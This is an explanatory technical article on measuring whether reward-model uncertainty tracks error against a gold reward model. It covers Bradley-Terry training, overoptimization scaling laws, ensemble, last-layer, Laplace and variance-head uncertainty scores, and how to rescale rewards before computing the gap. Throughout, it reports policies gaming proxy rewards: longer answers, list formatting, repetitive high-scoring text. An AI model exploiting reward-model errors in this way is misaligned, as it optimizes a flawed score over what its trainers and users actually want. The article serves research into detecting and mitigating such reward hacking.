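# Rank correlation between reward-model uncertainty and error against a gold reward

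## Gold rewards, proxy rewards and the question the correlation answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. Because the scores are imperfect, enough of this training tends to favour responses that the reward model scores too high. One proposed remedy is to estimate the uncertainty of each score and discount the reward where the uncertainty is large. This can help only if the estimated uncertainty is larger where the error is larger. A natural way to check is to compute the rank correlation between uncertainty and error over many responses.

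Checking whether a reward model's uncertainty tracks its error requires knowing the error. Human judgment doesn't provide a true score to measure that error against, only a few expensive and often contradictory opinions. Researchers therefore run a synthetic experiment in which another reward model, usually a larger one, stands in for people. Its scores are treated as the truth, so it is called the gold reward model. The model being studied is called the proxy reward model.

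### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data are comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one, without grading either. To get from picks to numbers, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that response y beats response y′ as

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

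and r is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time; a lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time, a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded picks become as probable as possible. In the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, this means minimizing the average over all comparisons of

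−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

with y⁺ the response that won and y⁻ the one that lost. If the network puts the winner 2 ahead, the comparison adds 0.13 to the sum; if it puts the winner 2 behind, 2.13.

This formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the loss. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the same order as the true reward does, so any increasing transformation of that reward would work. The raw outputs of two reward models therefore do not share a scale, and anyone subtracting one from the other has to rescale them first.

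### Optimizing a policy against the reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model that writes the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to optimize it is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used best-of-n on summaries and called the result "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

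Reinforcement learning does change the weights, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which moves the policy in many small steps. Left alone, these steps can carry it a long way from the model it started as, so trainers commonly subtract a penalty and maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the current policy, π_ref is the starting policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref, and a smaller β, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, leaves more freedom to increase reward.

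The divergence also measures how much optimization has taken place. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so the compute needed for best-of-n grows quickly.

### The experiment with a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built a setup that later work often reuses. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response that the gold model scored higher was always labelled as preferred, so the labels had no noise. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxies with 3 million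 to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The training data recorded which response won but not the difference in score. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored its responses with the gold model, without using those scores in the optimization.

The proxy reward rises throughout. The gold reward rises at first, levels off, and then falls while the proxy reward is still rising. This last stage is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty weight above). Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence (calculated here). They chose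 this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it held when they later tested it at 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both made the decline milder.

Later experiments have found the same overall shape but revised the details. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive and test a law in which the attainable gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes a similar decline in direct preference optimization and related methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

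The fall in gold reward also indicates what kind of error a proxy makes. Suppose the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward would then partly select for lucky noise, but the expected gold reward would still rise with every gain in proxy reward, at the rate Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). Since the gold reward eventually falls in the experiments, some of the error must be of another kind. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect errors on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops improving the answers.

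A KL penalty guards against this by discouraging every departure from the starting policy, good or bad. In the same experiments, its effect on the gold reward was similar to that of early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. An uncertainty score for each response could be more selective, provided it is high for the responses where the proxy reward has large errors.

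### Noisy labels and missing knowledge

Writers on machine learning usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use "aleatoric" for the part that comes from chance, which further information cannot remove, and "epistemic" for the part that comes from ignorance, which it could. Their examples are a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word.

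In preference data the aleatoric part is labeller disagreement. Human annotators typically agree with one another 60 to 75% of the time, according to Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The epistemic part is large when the training set holds few comparisons that bear on a response like the one at hand. *RewardUQ* makes the division sharp: under the Bradley-Terry model all the randomness sits in the label, while the reward behind it is a fixed function, so that uncertainty about the reward is entirely epistemic. (Some methods drop this assumption and let the reward itself be random, with a spread that differs between responses.)

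The error against a gold model is deterministic. The gold model and the trained proxy are both fixed functions, so the same response always yields the same two scores and the same difference. There is therefore no particular reason to expect an uncertainty score that mostly reflects label noise, such as one that is high whenever two responses are nearly tied, to correlate with this error. Label noise can still affect the error indirectly by corrupting the proxy's training data. To include this effect, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold model's labels in some experiments, but still evaluated the results with the gold model's own scores.

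More data would not necessarily remove epistemic uncertainty, since Hüllermeier and Waegeman also use the term for uncertainty about whether one has chosen the right type of model. A proxy with 3 million parameters may be unable to reproduce a gold model with 6 billion, however many comparisons it gets. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model is deliberately much larger to imitate a real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Part of the error therefore comes from limited data and part from limited capacity, and how much of either an uncertainty score can detect depends on how one computes it.

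*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines a model's uncertainty as the loss one would expect if the model's predictive distribution were right. Error is the loss against some outside reference. A model can have low uncertainty and be badly wrong, so whether uncertainty and error go together has to be measured. The paper criticizes earlier work for linking the two too directly.

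### What the correlation measures

Each response i in a set of N has a gap gᵢ, the absolute difference between its proxy reward and its gold reward once both are on a common scale. It also has an uncertainty score uᵢ, such as the spread of the rewards that several separately trained proxies give it. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the responses by uᵢ matches their order by gᵢ. It ranges from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and values near 0 mean that neither order helps much in predicting the other.

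Only the order of the uncertainty scores affects the coefficient, so they can be in any unit, and a method whose scores are all ten times too small gets the same coefficient as one whose scores are the right size. The gap also has no sign, so it is the same for a response that the proxy scores two units too low as for one it scores two units too high, although only the overestimate makes an optimizer more likely to select the response.

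Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, asked a similar question a few months before the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. They trained an "oracle" on a full set of human comparisons of summaries, drew new labels at random from its predicted probabilities, and trained a group of reward models on a subset of the data. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the variance of the group's predictions and the group's error. Both approaches replace human labelers with a network, so the true values are known exactly. Gleave and Irving measured error on each pair of summaries as the KL divergence between predicted and true label probabilities, whereas error against a gold reward is a gap in reward on a single response.

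Using a gold model helps most with unusual responses. In their largest best-of-n runs, Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 12.5 million in all, and scored every one with both the proxy and the gold model. Generation and scoring together took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume for human labellers, comparing each response just once would take around 500 years of full-time work (calculated here). With a gold model, the gap between proxy and gold reward can be measured for every response, including those where a warning would be most useful, the rare high-scoring ones that appear only under heavy optimization and resemble no training comparison.

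### The gold model is a network too

The drawback is that the gap measures distance from another network and leaves out the difference between that network and people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. Labels can fail to match what people want, for example when labellers choose responses that only appear to do what was asked, and optimization can exploit this mismatch as it exploits the proxy's. The synthetic setup cannot capture this problem because its labels are the truth by definition. Gao and colleagues add that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. In their experiments, the gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture.

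Suppose the gold model and the proxy both overrate answers that sound confident. The gap between their scores on such answers is then small, even where people would object strongly. An uncertainty score that is high on these answers counts as a false alarm and lowers the correlation. When the two models share errors, a method that misses them can therefore get a higher correlation than one that flags them, and nothing in the experiment would reveal this.

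Using unrelated models should reduce this, though it is hard to say by how much. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for research on human feedback, and trained their proxies from the separate Pythia series. Aouad and colleagues paired a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama family with proxies from the Qwen3 family. Another option is to change the source of the labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a gold reward model for its other experiments but repeats training and evaluation with feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model. This guards against the quirks of one gold model, but the feedback still comes from a language model, and how far it is from human judgment remains unknown.

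## Uncertainty scores and the part of the error they can register

A reward model trained on comparisons returns one number per response, without indicating how reliable it is. Researchers get an uncertainty score by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, by measuring how far a response lies from one model's training data, or by training a model to output a spread along with the reward. Each method detects some causes of error and misses others. How well a score correlates with the error against a gold reward depends largely on how much of that error comes from causes the method detects.

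### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of K reward models trained for the same task with something varied between them, usually the random seed. Each member k gives a response y to a prompt x a reward r_k(x, y). The mean r̄ serves as the ensemble's reward, and the ensemble spread serves as the uncertainty score:

spread(x, y) = √( Σ_k (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) ).

Some papers use the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. This choice doesn't affect a rank correlation, because squaring non-negative numbers preserves their order.

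The members can be complete networks, but then all K of them have to stay in memory during reinforcement learning and score every response. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ of a pretrained model and learns only an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the addition has 1.6% as many parameters as the matrix itself (calculated here). An ensemble then needs one copy of the large model and K sets of additions. An even smaller ensemble freezes the whole language model and trains K small heads, each of which turns the model's last-layer output into a reward. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and gets K different rewards by switching off random parts of the last-layer output.

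Ensembles that take less compute have members with more in common. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, cite earlier findings that ensembles differing only in the last layer bring limited improvement, and a criticism that the members of plain LoRA ensembles are too similar. *RewardUQ* addresses this with a penalty that pulls each member back towards its own random starting weights. The members still agree where the comparisons determine the reward, because they all have to fit the same comparisons, but their different starting weights make their rewards differ elsewhere.

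Members can also disagree for a reason unrelated to response quality. Since the Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between rewards, each member may add a different constant to all its rewards for a prompt. If two members agree on every difference between the responses to a prompt, but one scores them all 3 higher, the spread is 2.1 for every response (calculated here), although both members rank the responses identically. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss, with a small positive η, which pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and notes that practitioners often overlook it. Without it, a correlation pooled over many prompts may partly reflect these arbitrary constants.

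### The part of the error that members share

Even with the offsets removed, spread measures only part of the error. One can write each member's reward as

r_k(x, y) = gold(x, y) + c(x, y) + d_k(x, y).

Here c is the shared error, the average error of all models the same training procedure could have produced with different seeds. The remainder d_k is specific to member k and averages to zero over those models. Subtracting the ensemble mean r̄ from r_k gives r_k − r̄ = d_k − d̄, where d̄ is the mean of the K remainders. The gold reward and the shared error cancel, so the spread depends only on the d_k.

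Two invented responses, each scored by three members, show what this can do to a ranking:

| Members' rewards | Mean | Gold reward | Spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The second response has ten times the spread, but its mean reward is 25 times closer to the gold reward. If a sample consisted mostly of pairs like this, the correlation between spread and gap would be negative. The spread measures disagreement correctly in both cases, but the members agree on a wrong reward in the first, and their errors happen to cancel in the second.

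Adding ensemble members doesn't reduce the shared error c. If the d_k are independent with variance v, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is c² + v/K. With c = 1 and v = 1, the expected squared error is 2 for a single model, of which half is shared, and 1.2 for the mean of five models, of which 83% is shared (calculated here). Averaging makes the reward more accurate, but spread can't measure most of the error that remains. The same spread may therefore correlate less well with the gap of the ensemble mean than with the gap of a single member.

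Spread can still correlate with the shared error indirectly. If unfamiliar responses tend to increase both c and the disagreement between members, a large spread will often accompany a large gap. The formula doesn't guarantee this, and it may hold for only some kinds of response.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

How much error ensemble members share depends on what the experimenter varied between them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with T5, a family of language models from Google. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

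The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more once optimization began. When one model chose the best of n responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its choices higher than models from other runs did, and this difference persisted in larger models. Given 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses more than half the time. The members of an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore share the errors inherited from pretraining, so those errors do not affect the spread of their scores.

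Varying the pretraining seed also improved best-of-n results. When the largest reward models chose among summaries, an ensemble of five pretraining seeds beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for five fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single model. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some errors with the reward models being tested. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, and ensembles again did better than single models.

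Reward models with different pretraining seeds still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of these models, about half of an assistant's answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied more from the original. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues saw similar changes when they trained policies against individual members of the ensemble, and concluded that the members all reward these features.

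The evidence for agreement is indirect, since it comes from how the policies changed rather than from the spread on each response. It is also incomplete for lists, because only three of the five members produced policies that used them about half the time. Because these experiments used human comparisons instead of a gold model, they can't show how large the gap was, but they do make it likely that the case in the first row of the table above occurs in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two responses are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can push responses into regions where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

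### A confidence width from the last layer

A different approach measures how unfamiliar a response is to one trained model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, start from the last-layer embedding e(x, y), the vector of numbers that the network computes for a prompt and response just before the reward. The reward itself is φᵀe, where φ is a vector of learned weights. Their uncertainty score is

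U(x, y) = b · √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) ), with M = λI + Σ e eᵀ.

The sum runs over both responses in every training comparison, and the small term λI ensures that M has an inverse. M is large in directions where the training data have many or long embeddings, and small elsewhere. If M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, a response with embedding (1, 0) gets U = 0.1b, and one with embedding (0, 1) gets U = b (calculated here). The inverse needs to be computed only once, and scoring a response then takes on the order of d² operations for d-dimensional embeddings.

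The factor b depends on the training data and the desired confidence level. Zhang and colleagues find it hard to set in advance, so they tune b², trying 1, 5, 10 and 15. All responses share the same b, so it does not affect a rank correlation.

They also try a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new point from its similarity to known points. With κ for the similarity function, its variance is

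κ(e, e) − κ(e, Φ) [G + σₙ²I]⁻¹ κ(Φ, e),

where Φ holds 2,000 randomly chosen training embeddings, G holds their similarities to each other, and σₙ² is the noise variance. With the common choice κ(e, e′) = exp(−‖e − e′‖²/2l²), similarity falls off with distance at a rate set by l. The variance is low near the sampled embeddings and approaches 1 far from all of them. Neither this formula nor the one for U contains a reward or a label. Labels affect them only through the training of the embedding.

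Both scores may therefore have an advantage over ensemble spread, since they can be high for a response that every ensemble member overrates. A summary much longer than any in the training data might have an unusual embedding and so a large U. Lists are a harder case because they occurred in about 8% of the training answers in the T5 experiments, so the corresponding direction in the embedding may look well covered even though half of the optimized answers use lists.

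The argument for using only the last layer is that pretraining produces general-purpose embeddings, while φ depends entirely on the preference data and is therefore less reliable on new responses. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining just the last layer made networks more robust to misleading features. The results with different pretraining seeds count against this argument, because changing the seed would hardly affect which responses a reward model overrates if errors in the embeddings were unimportant. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same objection and name Zhang's method among those that account for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty in the pretrained representation. However, Eisenstein's reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and Zhang's had 7 billion, so the size of the problem may differ.

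M also has a weakness of its own. It adds up the embeddings of individual responses, whereas the loss depends only on differences between two responses to the same prompt. If part of the embedding encodes the topic of the prompt, both responses share it, and the comparisons contain no information about the weight it should have in φ. M nevertheless counts this direction as well covered. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* avoids this by using √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is again the embedding and

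H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The weight w is largest for comparisons that the model scores as near ties, though *RewardUQ* leaves w out to save computation. In its tests on human and AI preference data, this method ranked highest in most settings but fell behind an ensemble of heads on one dataset, and no method was consistently best.

### Why a bound is not a correlation

Zhang and colleagues justify U with a theorem, their Theorem 3.1. With probability 1 − δ,

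|r*(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ U(x, y) + C,

where r* is the true reward, r̂ is the reward model's estimate and C is a constant. In a synthetic experiment r* is the gold reward, so the left side is the gap. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network is infinitely wide, and that its neural tangent kernel is positive definite. This kernel is a matrix of similarities between training examples, computed from the gradients of the network's output. In the infinite-width limit the kernel stays fixed during training, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Real networks have finite width. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to earlier work that used similar ones to analyse language models successfully.

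The proof first limits the error in the last-layer weights. If φ* are the best possible weights, then √((φ − φ*)ᵀM(φ − φ*)) ≤ b with probability 1 − δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the error in the reward, |eᵀ(φ − φ*)| ≤ b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), which is U. C is an upper limit on the error from the lower layers. Zhang and colleagues drop C when they compare responses because it is the same for all of them. But the actual error from the lower layers can be near zero for one response and near C for another, and U does not measure that difference.

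If C is zero, a response with a low U must have a small gap, but one with a high U may have any gap from zero to U. For example, three responses with U equal to 1, 2 and 3 could have gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These values satisfy the theorem, but the gaps shrink as U rises, so the rank correlation is −1 (calculated here). If C were 2, even a response with U close to zero could have a gap of 2.

Concluding that gaps are larger on average where U is high requires an assumption about how the error in φ is distributed. If the error is normal with a covariance proportional to M⁻¹, the typical gap is proportional to U. Bayesian methods make assumptions of this kind. Individual gaps still vary around their typical size, which limits the correlation even when the assumption is correct.

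A more recent paper makes a similar bound its starting point. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of uncertain rewards in grid worlds and simulated robot control, without language models. The method relies on an assumption that Singha calls "Uncertainty–Misspecification Correlation":

E[|Δ(s, a)|] ≤ f(σ_m(s, a), σ_h(s, a)).

Here Δ is the difference between the proxy and true reward for an action a in a state s. The term σ_m is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks that estimate the action's long-term value, σ_h is the disagreement among simulated annotators, and f increases in both. Despite its name, the condition is an upper bound, so it can hold even if larger uncertainty goes with smaller errors. For example, if no error exceeds B, the function f = B + σ_m + σ_h always satisfies it. Discounting uncertain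 rewards relies on the stronger claim that errors tend to be larger where uncertainty is higher.

### A Laplace approximation over LoRA weights

Yang and colleagues extend the uncertainty from the last layer to LoRA weights. They first train the proxy as usual, which gives the most probable weights θ̂ under a normal prior. They then approximate the distribution of plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on θ̂. Its covariance Σ comes from the curvature of the log-probability at that point. Where the log-probability falls steeply as a weight changes, the data determine the weight well and its variance is small. This is the Laplace approximation. Finally, they treat the reward as linear in the weights near θ̂, so that its variance is

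Λ(x, y) = gᵀ Σ g,

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the LoRA weights, and √Λ is the standard deviation. The formula has the same form as U², with g in place of e and Σ in place of b²M⁻¹. For a model in which only a linear head is trainable, g is the embedding itself.

They applied this to a proxy with 70 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. They wanted to detect errors like one from their experiments, in which a heavily optimized policy was asked for a company that gives back to its community and produced a long string of phrases about ensuring "quality and quality". The proxy scored the response 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

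Because LoRA weights also change the embedding, Λ can include some of the error that Zhang's theorem puts into C. But Λ still treats the frozen pretrained weights as certain. It also covers only the region around one solution, so it misses other sets of weights that would fit the comparisons equally well but rate a new response differently. An ensemble can reach several such solutions, and Yang and colleagues also combine the two methods. For the mean reward of K models, they use the variance (1/K²) Σ_k Λ_k, which assumes that the models' errors are independent. For five models with a variance of 1 each, this gives 0.2. Averaging doesn't reduce error that the models share, and the formula also leaves out the disagreement between their mean rewards.

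### Heads that predict a variance

A reward model can also output a variance directly. In Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, the last layer feeds a head that returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The training data contain a numerical rating R for each attribute, and training by maximum likelihood minimizes, up to a constant, the average of

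(R − μ)²/(2s²) + log s.

A small s increases the penalty for large errors, and a large s adds a penalty whatever the size of the error. For a group of responses that the network can't tell apart, the best s² is the average squared difference between R and μ. If such responses have ratings of 2, 3 and 4, this gives μ = 3 and s² = 2/3 (calculated here). The uncertainty score is the sum of the variances over the attributes.

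*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), needs only comparisons between responses. It gives each response a normal distribution of rewards. The probability that the first response wins is the average of σ(z), where z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². If the two variances sum to 4, a lead (μ₁ − μ₂) of 2 gives the first response a 78% chance of winning, compared with 88% if both variances were zero (calculated here). High variance therefore reduces the loss on wrong predictions with a large lead, and training raises the variance for these predictions and lowers it for correct ones.

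In both methods the variance mainly reflects how unpredictable the labels are, so there is little reason to expect it to track the gap. If people disagree about a familiar kind of response, more data will improve the estimate of the mean, but the predicted variance will stay high. For an unfamiliar response, the loss doesn't directly constrain the variance. The network extrapolates from other responses, and may well output a small variance if the nearest training examples had consistent labels. Lou and colleagues call this variance aleatoric. For epistemic uncertainty they train three such models and use the largest difference between their rewards, which again measures disagreement and misses error the models share.

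A variance head can reflect some of the proxy's own errors. If the network is too small to fit certain responses, the differences between R and μ stay large in training even with perfect labels, and s grows with them. s could then correlate positively with the gap for responses that resemble the training data.

Both papers report that their scores also rise on unfamiliar data. Lou and colleagues found larger variances on arithmetic problems, which they used as a stand-in for unfamiliar responses. Their model also predicted preferences more accurately on held-out data when they removed responses with high uncertainty. But accuracy here is agreement with the labels, so removing responses based on a score that identifies noisy labels would also improve it, even if the score didn't detect any error in the underlying reward.

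Sun and colleagues found higher uncertainty on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while an ensemble of five models showed little difference. They don't use s itself as the score, because they consider a variance meaningful only relative to the differences between rewards. Instead they calculate how much the reward distribution of a response overlaps with those of other responses, and average the results. For two responses the overlap, known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is

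√( 2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) ).

When comparing domains, they averaged this over pairs from the same dataset. A model that gave all Japanese answers nearly the same reward would therefore appear very uncertain about Japanese, even if s were no larger than for English. Their other test, which reversed a growing share of the training labels, is more clearly about noise. Uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should when the labels become consistent in the opposite direction.

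The overlap formula can also become unreliable under heavy optimization. If s is 1 for every response, two responses have an overlap of 1 when their means are equal but only 0.14 when their means differ by 4 (calculated here). Raising a response's proxy reward well above the rest therefore lowers its uncertainty, whether or not its gold reward also rises. During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues compare each response with the most recently sampled ones, which reduces the problem because the reference group changes with the policy. In best-of-n with a fixed reference group, the responses with the highest proxy rewards could get the lowest uncertainty scores.

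## Measuring the gap and computing Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

Once every response has an uncertainty score and a gap, computing a rank correlation takes one line of code. Most mistakes happen earlier, when the researcher subtracts one network's reward from another's to get the gap.

### Putting proxy and gold on a common scale

Suppose a proxy gives every response twice its gold reward. It ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n would pick the same ones with either model. But the raw difference between the two rewards equals the gold reward, so the best and worst responses have the largest gaps. An uncertainty score could correlate with this gap only by being high for very good and very bad responses.

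If the proxy also makes real errors, the wrong scale can hide them. In this invented example the proxy is again twice too large:

| Response | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Raw gap | Gap after halving the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Response A has the largest raw gap, but the smallest one after the correction.

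Labels without noise make such differences in scale likely. Doubling a correct lead of 2 cuts a comparison's loss from 0.13 to 0.02 (calculated here), so training can keep lowering the loss by stretching the rewards. Gao and colleagues corrected for this after their experiments. They replaced the hard labels of the validation comparisons with the gold model's probabilities and multiplied the proxy rewards by the factor a that minimizes the sum of

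−p log σ(aΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−aΔ).

Δ is the difference between the proxy rewards of two responses, and p is the gold model's probability that the first is preferred. For the doubled proxy, this gives a = 1/2. Each reward model was also shifted so that responses from the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold rewards were divided by their standard deviation. Computing a gap this way therefore requires either taking p from the gold rewards after that division or dividing the proxy rewards by the same standard deviation.

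Measuring the gap between the proxy and gold rewards requires putting both on the same scale. Many papers on overoptimization don't need to do this. Coste and colleagues, for example, plot the gold reward on the left axis and the proxy reward on the right, which is enough to see one curve fall while the other rises.

### Offsets that differ between prompts

Shifting all of a reward model's scores by one constant removes only their average offset. The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine a separate constant C(x) for each prompt x, and the gold model also has such offsets if it was trained on comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device", and that applies to both models.

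If proxy and gold differ by an offset of 3 on one prompt, and the errors among its responses are at most 0.5, every response to that prompt has a gap between 2.5 and 3.5. In a sample pooled over many prompts, all of these responses could rank near the top by gap. But the offset doesn't harm optimization. As Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) note in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a policy's probabilities sum to one for each prompt, so a constant for that prompt adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward.

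One remedy is to standardize each model's rewards, using the mean and standard deviation of its rewards on responses from the starting policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses such z-scores to judge attacks on a proxy. Under its stricter criterion, an attack succeeds if the response's proxy reward is above the starting policy's average and its gold reward is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the starting policy's average.

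Standardizing within each prompt also removes C(x). *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which describes a training method for software-engineering agents, does this with Bradley-Terry scores because they have no shared scale across tasks. But standardizing also removes real differences in spread between prompts. If the gold rewards are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one prompt and −2, 0 and 2 for another, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. An error of 0.1 on the first prompt then counts as much as an error of 2 on the second. Subtracting each prompt's own mean but dividing by one standard deviation for all prompts avoids this.

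The mean should come from the starting policy's responses even when the study is about a later policy. If, after optimization, the later policy's answers to a prompt are all overrated by 3, subtracting the mean over those answers would remove the error the study is meant to find.

Another option is to regress gold on proxy by least squares, gold ≈ a + b · proxy, and use the distance from the fitted line as the gap. This gives different gaps from standardization whenever the proxy is imperfect. Suppose both rewards are standardized and their correlation is 0.7. A response with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2.1. If its gold reward is exactly 2.1, standardization gives it a gap of 0.9 and regression a gap of 0 (calculated here). Standardization therefore tends to assign larger gaps to responses with extreme proxy rewards, even if the proxy is equally accurate everywhere.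 Regression removes this pattern, and best-of-n picks the same responses from a + b · proxy as from the proxy itself if b is positive. The fit should again use the starting policy's responses. A line fitted to overoptimized responses could have a negative slope, and the decline in gold reward would then count as correctly predicted. However, a line fitted to the starting policy's responses has to extrapolate to much higher proxy rewards than it was fitted on.

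A researcher can also avoid offsets by working with two responses y and y′ to the same prompt. The error is then

b[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] − [gold(x, y) − gold(x, y′)],

from which every constant for the prompt cancels, though the scale factor b still matters. This error matches what best-of-n depends on, because the choice among responses to one prompt uses only differences. If the proxy overrates both responses by 2, the error is zero. The cost is that the result describes pairs, so it needs an uncertainty score for pairs too.

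### Offsets between ensemble members

Offsets also inflate ensemble spread. If member k gives a response the reward s_k(x, y) + C_k(x), the variance across members is

Var(s_k) + Var(C_k) + 2 Cov(s_k, C_k),

and only the first term is free of the offsets. The penalty on the sum of the two rewards in a comparison limits the other two, and *RewardUQ* warns of poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates without it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or the lowest reward in an ensemble would be meaningless too, though reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't have this problem. The penalty does nothing, however, to align the members with a gold model that has different offsets.

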